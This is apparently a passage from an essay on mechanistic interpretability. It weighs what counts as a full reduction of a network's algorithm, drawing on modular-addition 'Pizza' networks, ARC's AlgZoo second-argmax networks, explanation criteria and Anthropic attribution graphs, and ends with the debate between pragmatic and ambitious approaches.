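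The transformers of Gross and colleagues had no MLP, and earlier studies of modular addition had checked what the MLP does by trying every input. Yip and colleagues explain how it works in Pizza networks. The midpoint of the two numbers lies at half the angle of their sum, so the MLP has to double this angle. Each neuron responds most strongly to one direction φ, and its effect on the output has almost exactly twice that angle. Adding up many neurons, with their directions spread around the circle, approximates the integral

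∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a+b−c))

where φ runs from −π to π, k is the frequency and c is a possible answer. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under a curve, and the approximation becomes exact as the neurons become infinitely numerous and evenly spread. The derivation of the gas law similarly replaces many molecules with a smooth average.

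We can bound the error of this approximation from the weights alone, in time proportional to the number of weights. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, neighbouring directions at one frequency were on average 0.054 radians apart. If they were exactly evenly spaced at that distance, the crudest bound would allow an error of about 0.17, compared with an average size of 0.42 for the integral. This bound is loose but informative, and computing it doesn't require running the MLP on all 3,481 pairs.

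Researchers don't yet know how to extend such proofs to large models. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how a proof could in principle start from a crosscoder, a tool that learns a common set of features for several layers of a model. A major source of error is that several features can affect the same neuron. Suppose one feature adds 2 to a ReLU neuron's input and another adds −1. The neuron outputs 1, but adding its responses to the two features separately gives 2. The proof has to bound all such discrepancies.

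### Predicting the performance of tiny networks

ARC treats an explanation of a network as an estimate of the network's performance, deduced from its structure. The estimate has to be accurate for the amount of computation it uses, but unlike a compact proof, it doesn't have to guarantee a lower bound.

The natural comparison is with sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting its mistakes. For a network that is right 95.3% of the time, 1,000 random inputs typically give the accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. An estimate based on an explanation should be at least as accurate if it uses the same amount of computation. ARC also has a stricter standard, called surprise accounting, which adds up, in bits, how surprising the facts used in the explanation are and how much surprise remains about the accuracy. ARC considers the network fully understood only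 if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network.

To test these ideas, ARC published AlgZoo, a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the "second argmax", the position of the second-largest number in a list.

A derivation from a network's weights can predict where the network fails, as it does for the smallest network ARC describes. This network has two hidden units and 10 parameters, and takes two numbers as input. Its ReLU units divide the plane of possible inputs into six wedges, and the output is linear within each wedge. In four wedges, a few comparisons between weights show that the answer is always correct. In the other two, the boundary between the network's two answers is tilted very slightly from the line where the inputs are equal. The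 angle between these lines gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to reach this precision. The explanation uses about 40 bits of surprise, which ARC thinks plausibly matches the optimisation that produced the network.

The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input, and is 98.5% accurate. ARC roughly matched the efficiency of sampling by exploiting approximate symmetries in the weights, and it believes it more or less fully understands the network.

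The network with 432 parameters has 16 hidden units, takes ten numbers as input, and is 95.3% accurate. ARC worked out approximately what five of the units compute. Some of them track the largest number seen when one item is left out. These values help with the task because the smallest maximum you can get by leaving out one number is the second-largest number in the list. For example, leaving out each number in turn from the list 3, 9, 7 gives maxima of 9, 7 and 9, and the second-largest number is 7. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that has 22 hidden units and is 99% accurate.

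The hand-built network shows that the algorithm works, but not that the trained network uses it. ARC could not match most of the trained network's units to those of the hand-built one, and most of the remaining 11 units are densely connected. ARC also had not tracked how the errors in its approximations add up. When it published the collection, it had no estimate for this network that could compete with sampling, and said finding one would be a major breakthrough.

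Training adds to the difficulty that comes from size. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports deductive estimates that beat sampling for wide networks with random weights, but trained networks remain a key challenge. A calculation can use the statistical regularities of random weights, but we must first find the structure that training adds. The paper suggests that finding it may require information about the course of training. If so, a derivation from the final weights alone may sometimes be impractical. Van Rossem and Saxe also used the course of training to explain why a parity network's states merge.

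### Criteria for explanations and for inferences

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of mechanistic interpretability, which requires real components and an unbroken causal chain, sets a minimum standard for explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, go on to ask which of two valid explanations we should prefer. They draw their criteria from several philosophical accounts of explanation, and give most importance to simplicity, success on new data, and being hard to vary. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small change to it increases

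log P(data | E) − k(E)

where k(E) measures the explanation's complexity. For example, adding a special rule for a single wrong prediction makes the data slightly more probable, but usually by less than the extra rule costs in complexity.

These criteria rank explanations, whereas the requirements for a reduction apply to one particular claim, so a result can satisfy one set without satisfying the other. A circuit tested by intervention can be a valid explanation in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense even if nobody has derived it from the weights. Conversely, a derivation such as Casey's need not trace a causal chain through the network's components.

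Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value general laws and explanations that unify several phenomena, and they find that circuit research does poorly on both. This matters for reductions too, because a separate derivation for each network doesn't explain why the networks are alike. They consider compact proofs promising because the method directly rewards accuracy and simplicity, but they note that scaling it to much larger models is an open problem.

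Hu and colleagues examine what researchers infer from different kinds of evidence. They ask researchers to treat the choice of neurons, circuits or trajectories as a hypothesis, and then to distinguish information that is present from information the network uses, a component's relevance from its role, and individual roles from their organisation. They illustrate the last distinction with an experiment on mice preparing a movement. When experimenters briefly silenced the relevant area in one hemisphere, its activity recovered, but when they silenced it in both, activity did not recover by the end of the delay before the movement. The results suggest that either side can sustain the preparation and restore the other.

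The final step in Hu and colleagues' procedure is to look for what stays the same across conditions and reconsider the original choice of level. They cite evidence that the algorithms of some circuits stay fairly constant across training and model size while the components that carry them out change. Looking for what stays the same helps decide which equivalence a claim of uniqueness should use. The procedure does not require researchers to derive the algorithm or bound its error, so a result could satisfy every step and still fall short of a reduction.

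Every conclusion about a reduction depends on how researchers measure the network. For example, the number of distinct states that van Rossem and Saxe found in a transformer depended heavily on their cutoff. Researchers who propose a bridging map should therefore check that other reasonable measurement choices give the same algorithm.

### Applying the requirements

An attribution graph is a more ambitious result because it concerns a large language model. Researchers at Anthropic published several for Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. To make each one, they replaced the model's MLPs with a separately trained network whose features are easier to interpret, then traced how the active features affected one another and the output on a particular prompt. They kept the attention patterns fixed and added error terms for the part of the MLPs' output that the features didn't reproduce.

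One of these graphs is for a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features related to Texas and features related to naming a capital together lead to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This suggests a two-step algorithm that finds the state and then its capital.

| Requirement | Parity automaton | Sentiment line attractor | Modular addition (Pizza) | Attribution graph (Dallas) |
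|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, explicit map | Yes: a flat boundary | Yes: position along a line | Yes: sines and cosines at a few frequencies | Partly: explicit features, but researchers group and name them by hand |
| Derivation from weights | Partly: treats very close states as identical | Partly: uses a linear approximation | Largely: bounds the MLP's error | Partly: computes effects with attention fixed |
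| Intervention | Untested in the trained network | Partly: removing modifier effects | Partly: ablations in related networks | Yes, for the swaps tried |
| Domain, error, horizon | Partly: tested to length 10,000, noise tolerance unknown | Partly: memory time known, no error bound for a whole review | Yes: all pairs, one pass | No: one prompt |
| Account of failures | Partly: explains which networks fail to generalise | Yes: fading and negation | Yes: numbers on opposite sides of the circle | Partly: error terms locate gaps without explaining them |
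| Uniqueness | Yes, for the minimal automaton | Not established | Disputed, depending on the level | Not established |

Some of these entries are judgements that researchers could reasonably dispute. None of the results meets every requirement. The missing evidence for the parity network seems quite easy to collect, since an experimenter could move the hidden state between regions and add noise of increasing size. The sentiment result needs an error bound that holds over a whole review, which is harder to establish because the linear approximation gets worse over many steps.

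The attribution graph does best on the intervention test, which is also the easiest to apply to a large model. It is good evidence of an intermediate step on one prompt but weak evidence of a general algorithm, because a model that finds the state and then its capital in one case may not do so for other cities or when the question is reworded. The researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

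### Is partial understanding enough?

Many interpretability researchers would say they never set out to produce a reduction. Neel Nanda, who led the original analysis of modular addition, argues for a "pragmatic" approach in which researchers work on real models and judge progress by empirical feedback, even when their understanding is partial. Researchers explained CLIP's mistake with the labelled apple without having to derive a complete algorithm, which supports his view.

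Ayonrinde and Jaburi's point about precision also partly supports this approach. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly needs less precision than someone who wants a guarantee. If a crude explanation is enough, the extra work of a derivation may bring no benefit.

Researchers with more ambitious aims think that partial explanations will fail when they matter most. Leo Gao wants circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, and expects this deeper understanding to carry over better when models change. Rare failures are another reason to want a fuller account. If a model makes no mistakes on 10,000 random tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. A partial explanation checked only on similar tests adds little assurance, whereas a derivation could cover untested inputs.

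ARC argues that the field has put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex networks, compared with partly understanding enormously complex ones. Large language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so anyone who hopes to understand such models completely should first be able to explain a network with a few hundred parameters. This is a persuasive argument about complete understanding, but it doesn't show that partial understanding of large models is useless in the meantime. A pragmatist could also take ARC's difficulties with a 432-parameter network as a reason to give up on complete understanding.

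The two sides need not disagree about any particular result. The Dallas graph is useful if it helps someone predict or change the model's answers, but calling it a reduction would require much more evidence. An ambitious approach also need not produce a readable algorithm. ARC ultimately wants automatic methods that can estimate any quantity of interest from a network's structure, whether or not a person can follow them. It describes this approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".
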